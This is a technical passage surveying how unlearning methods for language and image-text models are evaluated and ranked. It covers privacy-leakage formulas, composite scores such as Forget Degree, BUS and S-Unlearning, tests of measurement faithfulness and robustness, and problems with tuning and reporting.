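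2. Knowledge memorisation. ROUGE compares the model's answers to questions about the forget set with the correct answers.
3. Privacy leakage. A membership inference attack tries to tell forgotten passages from unseen ones.
4. Utility. The model answers questions about the retain set.
5. Scalability. The evaluator tracks utility as the forget set grows, from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens of news.
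6. Sustainability. The evaluator tracks utility over successive deletion requests, four in the experiments.

Only the formula for privacy leakage uses the retain-only model. Lee and colleagues also report that model's verbatim memorisation, knowledge memorisation and utility for comparison, but they treat less memorisation as better even below the retain-only model's level. They stop gradient ascent and NPO once the unlearned model's utility falls below that of the retain-only model.

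The attack scores each passage by its least likely tokens. Pick one forgotten passage and one unseen passage at random, and let AUC be the chance that the forgotten one looks less familiar to the model. Then:

privacy leakage = [AUC(θᵤ) − AUC(θ*)] / AUC(θ*)

where θ* is the retain-only model. A negative value means that the forgotten text still looks too familiar, and a positive value means that it looks too strange. MUSE accepts anything within 5% of zero. These are some of the results on news:

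| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retain-only | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 40.5 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

The retain-only model's AUC is 0.47, close to chance. The NPO model's leakage of +105.8% therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.47 × 2.058, or 0.97. An attacker who always picks the passage less familiar to the model finds the deleted article in 97% of pairs. With the original model, the attacker would pick the more familiar passage and be right more than 99% of the time, so unlearning reversed the signal but barely weakened it.

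Gradient ascent comes closest to passing the privacy test, but its utility is zero. If a model assigns all text the same low probability, those probabilities can't be used to tell which passages it was trained on.

### Whether MUSE needs an overall score

MUSE reports its criteria separately instead of combining them into one score. A publisher may care most about copied text, a patient may care most about whether an attacker can link them to a disease through a medical model's training data, and the company needs a model that works. Any fixed set of weights would favour some of them over others. Separate scores also show how a method failed, which a single number would hide. After unlearning with NPO, the model no longer copied the articles but kept most of the facts, while task vectors changed the model very little.

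Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, argue that reporting separate measures can give one result too much weight and obscure the overall trade-off. Without a fixed rule for combining the measures, the designer of a new method can also emphasise whichever one makes the method look best. A researcher who wants software to search through hundreds of settings also has to give it a score to maximise.

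### Comparing whole output distributions

ROUGE and the truth ratio both depend on answers that somebody wrote in advance. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* proposes a score called FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence), which uses answers that the models generate themselves. If p_U and p_R are the probabilities that the unlearned and retain-only models give to an answer x, then:

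FADE = E[log(p_R(x) / p_U(x)), for x drawn from p_R] + E[log(p_U(x) / p_R(x)), for x drawn from p_U]

The evaluator draws 100 answers to each question from each model and averages the log ratios. The first term is large when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the retain-only model's answers, and the second is large when the retain-only model assigns low probability to the unlearned model's answers. Identical models score zero. Two retain-only models trained with different random seeds differ a little, so the score between them is a realistic target.

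One TOFU question asks about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. A retain-only model was not trained on the answer, and its most probable answer, a professional videographer, has a probability of about 30%. The same answer has probabilities of about 6% and 0.2% in two other retain-only models, and about one in 80 billion in a model unlearned with NPO.

None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to the target. NPO and a method that teaches refusals often levelled off far from it, while gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as unlearning continued. Inverted hinge loss achieved nearly the best possible forget quality and model utility on the 400-question forget set, but the model trained with it typically repeated the word "the" when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father.

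The pattern was similar for image generators, for which the calculation is only approximate. Two methods prevented a classifier from recognising Monet's style in at least 99% of images, but their FADE scores were 181 and 335, compared with 84 for the original model and 0.27 between two retain-only models.

FADE has no upper limit, so a few answers to which one model assigns almost zero probability can dominate the average. A fluent model that confidently gives wrong answers and a broken one that repeats "the" can both score very badly, although a user would much prefer the fluent one. FADE also penalises a refusal if the retain-only model would have guessed, even when a company would prefer the refusal.

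### Forget Degree and Retain Utility

Xu and colleagues keep the prewritten answers but repair two other features of TOFU. They drop the paraphrases, which they consider a source of bias, and apply the same three measures to the forget and retain sets: answer probability, ROUGE-L and the share of correct tokens. The first step is to take the geometric mean of the three on each set, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. The retain-only model's values, F* and R*, then serve as denominators:

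Forget Degree = max(0, 1 − |F/F* − 1|)

Retain Utility = max(0, 1 − |R/R* − 1|)

The retain-only model scores exactly 1 on both by construction, and a deviation in either direction lowers the score. A few invented cases show how Forget Degree behaves:

| Model | Probability | ROUGE-L | Token accuracy | F | Forget Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
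| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Forgets slightly too little | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Never produces a correct token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two errors that cancel | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Forget Degree gives total suppression a score of zero, which is a clear improvement on scores that count it as success. But as the last row shows, a ROUGE score that is twice as high as it should be can make up for a probability that is half what it should be. This happens because Forget Degree combines the measurements before comparing them with the reference, whereas the average gap and the tug-of-war score subtract the reference from each measurement first.

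Dividing by F* also makes the score stricter when the retain-only model has a low F*. If F* is 0.02, a model with an F of 0.04 scores zero, although the absolute difference is only 0.02.

The name "Forget Degree" is misleading too, because a low value can mean too much forgetting. Xu and colleagues tested methods on a series of deletion requests involving personal, copyrighted and harmful text generated by GPT-4o. After 300 requests, gradient ascent had a Forget Degree of 0.00 on Llama-3-8B because the model had forgotten too much. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, had fallen to 24%, about what guessing would give, while the retain-only model scored 66%. Their own method scored 0.73 on Forget Degree and 0.71 on Retain Utility, and the model kept almost all of its MMLU accuracy.

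### Doing without the retain-only model

Miao and colleagues object to any score that needs a retain-only model. Somebody checking a real deletion request does not have one, and a company that had one could simply use it instead of unlearning. Their alternative starts from the public model that the company fine-tuned:

1. Use a language model to find the few tokens in each answer that carry the fact.
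2. Record how much confidence the unlearned model and the public model each have in those tokens, on the forget set and on similar questions that neither has trained on.
3. Use the difference on the unseen questions to estimate how fine-tuning on the retained data changes confidence in general.
4. Correct the public model's results on the forget set by that amount, and compare them with the unlearned model's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

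The corrected public model stands in for the retain-only model. This works only if the public model had not already learned the material and fine-tuning affects the unseen questions in much the same way as the forgotten ones.

Other composite scores have no target for forgetting except the lowest possible value. Yu, Duan and colleagues report a Balanced Unlearning Score (BUS) for TOFU. They first calculate a forgetting score, CFI, as the harmonic mean of three numbers: 1 minus the probability of the forgotten answers, 1 minus their ROUGE score, and the truth ratio. BUS then combines CFI with model utility, and the published values match the harmonic mean of the two. These are their results for Qwen3-4B on the 400-question forget set:

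| Model | Forget ROUGE | Extraction strength | Utility | CFI | BUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Retain-only | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.516 |
| RMU | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.522 |
| Cascade | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.523 |

Two unlearned models score slightly higher on BUS than the retain-only model, which never saw the forgotten authors. Cascade has the highest score in the table, but its advantage over the retain-only model comes from over-forgetting. Its normal answers share almost no words with the correct ones, whereas the retain-only model's share about 40%, much of it presumably ordinary sentence structure. Cascade also still holds more of the forgotten material than it should. Its extraction strength, which measures how easily the forgotten answers can still be drawn out, is 0.47, five times the retain-only model's.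 BUS does not include this measure.

### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

A researcher can compare methods on two goals without choosing a formula to combine them. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the **Pareto front**. Choosing between two models on the front means accepting a worse score on one goal for a better score on the other.

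Yu, Duan and colleagues tested ten unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B. Only three are on the Pareto front for forgetting, measured by CFI, and model utility: Cascade (CFI 0.717, utility 0.615), AltPO (0.711, 0.621) and UNDIAL (0.538, 0.710). AltPO, for example, beats NPO on both scores, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose NPO.

A useless model can be on TOFU's Pareto front, although Maini and colleagues write that models producing gibberish lie far from it. If a broken model has the highest forget quality of all the unlearned models, none of them dominates it, so it belongs on the front even with a utility close to zero.

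**Hypervolume** reduces the front to a single number. Each model is a point on a plot with forgetting on one axis and utility on the other, and each point forms a rectangle with the origin at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. AltPO's and Cascade's rectangles each have an area of 0.44, and UNDIAL's has an area of 0.38. The three overlap almost completely, so together they cover 0.49. A broken model with perfect forgetting and a utility of 0.01 would have a rectangle with an area of only 0.01.

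Hypervolume is most useful when each method produces several models, for example at different learning rates, because it scores the whole range of trade-offs. Adding a setting can increase the area but never reduce it, so a fair comparison gives every method the same number of settings. The result also depends on where the origin is and how the axes are scaled. Like BUS, hypervolume treats higher values on each axis as better, so if forgetting is measured as low accuracy, over-forgetting raises the score. An evaluator can avoid this by plotting closeness to the retain-only model instead.

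For a single model, the hypervolume is one rectangle, and its area is the product of the two scores. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, use this special case for a score called S-Unlearning. They apply it to hazardous knowledge, measured by accuracy on WMDP, and to toxic language. General ability is accuracy on MMLU. Both exams have four options per question, so they subtract the 25% that guessing would earn:

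S-Unlearning = Ū · R̄, where R̄ = (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

R̄ is limited to between 0 and 1. For hazardous knowledge, Ū is WMDP accuracy with the same correction applied, reversed so that lower accuracy gives a higher score. For toxicity, Ū is 1 minus the toxicity of the model's output.

Suppose a model scores 60% on WMDP and 65% on MMLU before unlearning. Then Ū and R̄ are both 0.53, and S-Unlearning is 0.28. If a method lowers WMDP to 25% and MMLU to 60%, S-Unlearning rises to 0.47. If it lowers both to 25%, S-Unlearning falls to zero.

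This correction for chance clearly shows when a model has collapsed. Atil and colleagues' new method for unlearning hazardous knowledge raised the score from 0.28 to 0.43 on Mistral-7B, but it scored 0.00 on Llama-3.1-8B, where general ability had fallen to chance.

The score is harder to compare between models. Even before unlearning, the four models scored between 0.27 and 0.30 on hazardous knowledge and between 0.32 and 0.43 on toxicity. A model with 65% accuracy on MMLU cannot score above 0.53 unless its general ability improves, however well it forgets.

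### Subtracting damage from forgetting

The original model can serve as the zero point instead. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, use a language model as a judge of answers to reworded questions, and count the worst result for each forgotten fact. Their forget quality is the percentage fall in that score from the original model's, which has nothing to do with TOFU's p-value. Retain degradation is the percentage fall on the retain set, and their composite is:

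unlearning quality = max(0, forget quality − retain degradation)

Doing nothing scores zero, so any positive value shows more forgetting than damage. The table gives some of their results on TOFU, along with how often a judge preferred each model's general writing to the original model's:

| Method | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Unlearning quality | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
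| ATWU (their method) | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 58% |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 11% |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | 50.5% |

JensUn ranks above RMU on unlearning quality, even though JensUn's general writing deteriorated so badly that the judge preferred the original model's in almost nine cases out of ten. Unlearning quality does not measure this damage because it covers only the forget and retain questions. Yüce and colleagues report the damage in separate columns and point it out.

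Subtraction also gives the two goals equal weight. A method that forgets everything and loses 40% of its retain score gets 60, the same as one that forgets 65% and loses 5%. The score cannot go below zero, so when damage exceeds forgetting, it doesn't show by how much. On RWKU, a benchmark of questions about real people, a refusal-based method had a forget quality of 12.3 and a retain degradation of 17.0, so it received the same zero as the untouched model.

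### When zero is the right target

A target of zero makes sense for toxic language, because a model can produce none and still work well. Hazardous knowledge is similar, except that the lowest sensible target on a multiple-choice exam is chance accuracy. A score should stop rewarding reductions in accuracy at that point, because accuracy well below chance usually means that the model still encodes the correct answer and selects a different one.

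For personal facts, a target score of zero rewards over-forgetting. The retain-only model makes plausible guesses in ordinary sentences, and some of its words match the correct answer. An unlearning method can score lower than the retain-only model only by making its answers less natural or by avoiding guesses that happen to be right, and, as in MUSE, doing so can reveal the deletion.

The choice of measurement matters as well as the purpose, as copyright shows. A publisher can reasonably demand that a model copy nothing from its books. But the retain-only models in MUSE, which never trained on the text being tested, have verbatim scores of 20.8 for news and 14.3 for Harry Potter, because any fluent continuation shares some words with the original. Gradient ascent reached zero on both by destroying the model. A test that counted only long, exact matches would suit the publisher's demand better,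 since a working model could realistically score zero on it.

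## Checking whether a score ranks methods correctly

When two scores disagree about which unlearning method is better, a researcher can test the scores on models whose knowledge is already known. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built a collection of such models from TOFU, using a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) and the forget set of 20 invented authors.

Thirty of their models trained on the facts about these authors, presented as the original questions and answers, as reworded answers, or as biographies. Another thirty trained without those facts, using the retain set alone, with wrong answers to the forget questions, or with biographies of celebrities. Each version of the data was used with five learning rates and two training lengths. This variety makes it harder for a measurement to succeed by detecting something other than the facts, such as a familiar format.

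**Faithfulness** is how well a measurement separates models with the facts from models without them, expressed as the area under the ROC curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of models with the facts that score above the threshold against the same share for models without them. The area is the chance that a random model with the facts scores higher than a random model without them. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

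**Robustness** is tested on unlearned models, of which Dorna and colleagues made about 400. For each measurement, they kept only models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and that the measurement classed as having forgotten. They then changed the models in two ways. Quantisation stores each weight with only four bits, and relearning trains the model on the forget set for one more pass. If m and m′ are the values before and after the change, with higher values meaning more knowledge, the scores are:

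Q = min(m / m′, 1) for quantisation

R = min(Δ* / Δᵤ, 1) for relearning

Here Δᵤ is the rise in the unlearned model's value and Δ* is the rise in the retain-only model's. The paper prints the first fraction upside down, but its description and figures fit this version. Quantisation adds no information, so if measured knowledge rises afterwards, the earlier measurement probably missed some. Relearning does add information, but if the unlearned model improves faster than a model trained on the facts for the first time, it probably still had some of them before relearning.

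ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, has a faithfulness of 0.79, so it orders about 710 of the 900 possible pairs of models correctly. It scores 0.93 for quantisation but 0.48 for relearning, roughly what it would score if every unlearned model improved twice as fast as the retain-only model. The harmonic mean of the quantisation and relearning scores is 0.64, and the harmonic mean of that and faithfulness is 0.70. The harmonic mean matters because a measurement that always returned the same value would be perfectly robust but useless.

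| Measurement | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, reworded answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
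| Membership attack, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership attack, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership attack, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership attack, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before each one.

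The membership inference attacks separate the two groups well but do badly after quantisation. Companies often quantise models before releasing them, so finding no trace of the forget set with an attack before quantisation is weak evidence about the released model.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 30 models in each group, a faithfulness of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04. This estimate treats the models as independent, although each training run supplied two of them.

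A low robustness score can also come from a weakness in the unlearning method rather than in the measurement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, ran an earlier test that compared measurements before and after four kinds of attack. They acknowledge that a large change could have either cause and that the two are hard to separate. They averaged over several models and methods to reduce the problem, and extraction strength scored best in their test too.

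### Ranking eight methods

Dorna and colleagues then used the four measurements at the top of the table to compare unlearning methods. Their composite score has three parts:

- **Forgetting** is the harmonic mean of 1 minus each of the four measurements.
- **Privacy** is the harmonic mean of four values showing how closely the membership attacks' results match those for the retain-only model.
- **Utility** is the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility and the fluency of answers to forget questions, relative to the original model.

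The overall score is the harmonic mean of the forgetting, utility and privacy scores. The researchers tried up to 27 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using only forgetting and utility, because a developer would not have the retain-only model that the privacy score requires.

Several of the methods are variations on earlier ones. SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length. AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, and IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to output "I don't know". UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the correct token.

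| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
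| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

(The paper prints 0.58 for the retain-only model in both rankings. The 0.47 here is the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores.)

SimNPO comes first because it forgets roughly as much as the retain-only model, has the best privacy score and loses no utility. Its lead over RMU is only 0.01. Without the privacy score, gradient difference moves from last place to first. Six of the eight methods also beat the retain-only model, so that version of the ranking rewards over-forgetting.

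Dorna and colleagues point out this reversal themselves. They say the field has no agreed rule for which measurements to use in choosing settings and which to keep for the final evaluation, and they leave the ideal ranking procedure to later work. They also caution that a good measurement may need more than faithfulness and robustness, and that critics have called the existing benchmarks weak measures of progress.

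Their way of choosing settings probably affected the result too. It favours settings that make the model forget as much as possible, and the privacy score then penalises the over-forgetting. Lee, Kim and Jo ranked the same eight methods on the same benchmark in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), but included privacy when choosing settings. AltPO came first with 0.78 and NPO second with 0.75, although both had scored 0.15 in the earlier study. SimNPO came third with 0.73, and UNDIAL dropped from third place to seventh. The two studies also searched different ranges of settings, which may explain part of the change.

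### A score based on activation patching

The main contribution of Lee and colleagues is the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which tests whether the original model can still recover a fact from the unlearned model's activations. For each forget question:

1. Give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of the words that carry the fact.
2. Replace one layer's activations at those words with the retain-only model's, and measure how far the log-probability falls. Repeat for every layer, and keep the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05.
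3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.
4. Divide the second drop by the first in each layer, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Average over the layers, giving more weight to those with a larger first drop.

A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as it is from the retain-only model. In one example, the retain-only model's activations at layer 13 lowered the log-probability of the answer "historical fiction" by 1.30, and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the fact was still recoverable.

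Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other measurements, using 150 unlearned models and two groups of 30 models like those in OpenUnlearning. UDS had the highest faithfulness (0.97) and the highest overall score (0.95). The logit lens, which passes each layer's activations directly through the original model's output layer, came second (0.90). Extraction strength was third (0.88) and again the best measurement that uses only a model's outputs.

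They also changed the robustness formulas to penalise movement in either direction. Quantisation can make a model write worse, for example, which lowers ROUGE without removing any knowledge, and the original formula treats that as perfect stability. The new relearning score is:

R = 1 − |Δᵤ − Δ*| / (|Δᵤ| + |Δ*|)

Under the revised test, the truth ratio's overall score fell from 0.73 to 0.54, and the score for ROUGE with reworded answers fell from 0.72 to 0.21. Lee and colleagues attribute ROUGE's instability to unlearned models regaining their answers much faster than the retain-only model learns them. Fast recovery cannot explain the drop from the earlier study, because the new formula penalizes it less. If an unlearned model improves three times as fast as the retain-only model, the old formula gives 0.33 and the new one gives 0.50. The lower scores must come from models that improved more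 slowly than the retain-only model or moved in the opposite direction, or from differences between the two collections of models.

UDS has a built-in advantage in the faithfulness test, since its two endpoints are a model trained with the facts and one trained without them. But four membership scores that also used the retain-only model scored only 0.69 to 0.79 overall, so access to the reference does not guarantee a high score. The limit of 1 in step 4 is a more serious weakness for ranking methods, because it gives a model that has over-forgotten the same score as one that matches the reference.

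### Models that handle images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He et al., 2026) applied the same kind of test to LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench, the collection of questions about people's profiles. BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a model's answer shares with the correct one, had the highest overall score of the 13 measurements.

| Measurement | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
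|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Truth ratio | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Membership attack, Min-K++ | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

BLEU's first place does not directly contradict the earlier results, because the two language-model studies did not test BLEU, and Chen and colleagues did not test extraction strength or exact memorisation. But all three studies tested ROUGE and the truth ratio, which look far more robust in Chen and colleagues' results.

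One reason is that Chen and colleagues calculate the quantisation ratio from evidence of forgetting, whereas OpenUnlearning calculates it from evidence of knowledge. Suppose measured knowledge rises from 0.10 to 0.15 after quantisation. The OpenUnlearning formula gives 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67. Measured as forgetting, the same change is a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, and the ratio is 0.85 / 0.90, or 0.94.

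That does not affect the relearning score, which depends only on differences. A more likely explanation for that score is that the models had little to recover. In the study's comparison of unlearning methods, the original model filled in 13.5% of the blanks correctly on the forget set, and the retain-only model filled in 12.5%. On multiple-choice questions they scored 39% and 37%. Khan and colleagues had excluded the same benchmark from their main study because even a gap of nearly 13 points was too small. If the original model barely learned the facts, unlearned models should relearn them about as fast as the retain-only model, and almost any measurement will look stable.

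The small gap also undermines the ranking of methods. Chen and colleagues averaged scores for forgetting, utility and resistance to attacks. The original model scored 0.622 with no unlearning, and the retain-only model scored 0.638. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor, which edits selected paths through the network, tied for first at 0.647, which is 0.025 above the original model. The researchers warn that the results may be optimistic because they chose each method's settings on the same data they used for the final scores, and they treat small differences as descriptive only.

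Their composite also makes little use of their own test. It leaves out BLEU but includes multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank accuracy, which were among the three least faithful measurements.

### What the test of known models leaves out

Even a perfect faithfulness score would show only that a measurement can distinguish models trained with the facts from models trained without them. An unlearned model belongs to neither group, because it learned the facts and then further training changed how it responds to questions about them. A measurement that works on the two groups may therefore score an unlearned model as having forgotten the facts when it has only suppressed them.

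In the "historical fiction" example, the logit lens scored the fact as 80% erased, compared with 21% for UDS, even though the logit lens has a faithfulness of 0.93. Lee and colleagues think unlearning changed how the layers represented the fact, so the fixed output layer could no longer decode it but the rest of the original model could.

Faithfulness also depends only on order. It is high when a measurement places models without the facts below models with them, and neither group contains a model that has over-forgotten. The forgetting score in OpenUnlearning combines four measurements with faithfulness between 0.71 and 0.95, yet it gives gradient difference 0.97 and the retain-only model 0.31. Each measurement may be detecting knowledge correctly, but the ranking is still bad because the score always treats less knowledge as better.

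The robustness tests use unlearned models, but nobody knows independently how much those models remember. Models with intermediate amounts of knowledge would help, and Lee and colleagues took a step in this direction by training models without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. On the 1B model, UDS was 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, close to the shares left out. However, these models learned or missed each fact through ordinary training, so the results do not settle whether the score is equally accurate after unlearning.

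### When every method gets the same settings

A valid score can still rank methods wrongly if the experimenter has tuned some of them badly. Khan and colleagues found that the order of six methods could reverse with the learning rate. Chew and colleagues examined this problem in GEMMU, their benchmark for models that handle images and text. They identify three common faults in earlier benchmarks:

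- testing on the same examples that the method used for unlearning;
- removing invented facts that the model learned in a recent fine-tuning, instead of knowledge from pretraining;
- giving every method the same training settings.

GEMMU covers 139 concepts (real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits), with separate training and test images for each. Its ranking score is average performance on the retained concepts minus average performance on the forgotten ones. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. At 0.00005, KL minimisation won by a wide margin, so the ranking at one learning rate did not hold at the other.

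Chew and colleagues therefore tuned nine methods separately. On LLaVA, gradient difference ranked first, SCRUB fourth, and MANU sixth. On Qwen3-VL-8B, SCRUB ranked first, gradient difference second, and MANU fifth. MANU, a newer method that prunes neurons, had previously beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench.

Tuning each method separately can still miss its best settings if the search range is too narrow. On Qwen, six of the eight methods that use a learning rate did best at the highest rate tried, which suggests that higher rates might have worked better. KL minimisation, for example, came seventh on Qwen and barely changed the model, but its search stopped at 0.00002, below the rate at which it had beaten RMU on LLaVA.

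The ranking score also has problems. It treats 0% accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about forgotten concepts as ideal, although guessing among four options would give 25%. LLaVA scored 0% on these questions after gradient difference. The score rewards new learning as well. Training a model to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten concepts, while also training it on the retained ones, raised fill-in-the-blank accuracy on retained images from 40% to 88%. This gain is unrelated to forgetting, but it helped the method rank second on LLaVA.

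### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

To test the second fault, Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with invented people and landmarks that they had taught the models by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the invented material dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller but still present when they averaged over eight methods. A method's success on TOFU-style facts may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it removes pretrained knowledge.

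They also give a mathematical argument. Fine-tuned knowledge can be removed by returning to the weights from before the fine-tuning, at no cost to what the model knew then. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier point. Suppose that forgetting requires a score for the target knowledge to fall by γ, and that moving the weights by one unit changes this score by at most K. The weights must then move by at least γ/K. If moving them a distance d lowers retained performance by at least μd²/2, minus a possible gain of at most ε₀d, the cost of forgetting is at least

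μγ² / 2K² − ε₀γ / K

This is above zero when ε₀ is small enough. The result depends heavily on the assumption about μ, that a large enough move in any direction harms retained knowledge. Chew and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. A large network may well have directions in which the weights can move a long way without much effect. Going back to the model from before fine-tuning is also less useful than it sounds, because in TOFU the model learns the retained authors in the same fine-tuning, so going back would erase them too.

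### Comparing methods at equal retention

Tuning still leaves the experimenter with methods that forget different amounts and retain different amounts. Wang and colleagues make the comparison easier by first bringing every model to about the same level of retention. They mix the weights of the original and unlearned models:

θ_mix = (1 − α)θₒ + αθᵤ

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned model at α = 1. For each method, the comparison uses the largest α that keeps extraction strength on the retain set above a chosen share of its original value. It then compares the methods' extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better. In the opening example, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO but retained less, so neither was clearly ahead before mixing, but NPO was better afterward.

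They preferred this to further tuning because a small change in settings could alter a model's behaviour abruptly, and even an intensive search often failed to reach the desired retention. Mixing changes the result smoothly and needs no new unlearning run. These are some of their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU:

| Method | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
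| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| KL minimisation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent had driven extraction strength close to zero on both the forget and retain sets. After mixing restored retention, it had hardly forgotten anything in the 5% setting. The older methods that also train on the retain set did well, but the best method changed with the size of the forget set.

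Retention was only roughly equal across these settings. The mixed models kept between 85% and 95% of the original extraction strength on the retain set, and that variation is large enough to affect close comparisons. In the 5% setting, however, KL minimisation and NPO had exactly the same retention, so their near-tie is fair.

The comparison tests a mixed model rather than the one the method produced. A gentler run of the same method might reach the same retention with a better model than linearly interpolating between two sets of weights gives. The comparison also has no target for forgetting, because Wang and colleagues avoided measurements that need a reference model. An experimenter with a retain-only model could keep the mixing step and rank methods by how close their extraction strength is to that model's.

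### What a fair comparison has to report

Readers can check a ranking only if they know how the experimenter chose each model. A paper should therefore list the settings tried for each method and the one selected, so that readers can see whether the best value was at the edge of the range. It should also state the selection rule, whether that rule used the reference model, and whether the final scores come from data not used for selection.

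The results table also needs to include the original and reference models and to show forgetting and retention separately. If the ranking depends on a composite score, a second ranking under another reasonable rule shows how much the choice of rule matters, as Dorna and colleagues' second ranking did.

Repeated training is the check most often missing. Chew and colleagues used a single random seed. The main OpenUnlearning ranking gives no error ranges, so SimNPO's lead of 0.01 could be due to chance. Lanyon and colleagues showed that results can vary widely between original models, and the NeurIPS competition organisers retrained their original model to check that the ranking held. Rankings of language-model methods need the same check, with tuning repeated on each new original model because the best settings may also change.

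## Models that match the reference in output but not inside

No formula for combining outputs can distinguish two models whose outputs are identical, even if one still holds the forgotten information. Suppose a network reduces each image to two features and adds them to get a "cat" score. Features of 2 and 1 give a score of 3, and so do features of 5 and −2. If an unlearned model adds 3 to the first feature of every forgotten image and subtracts 3 from the second, the scores stay the same, but the shift in the features still identifies the forgotten images.

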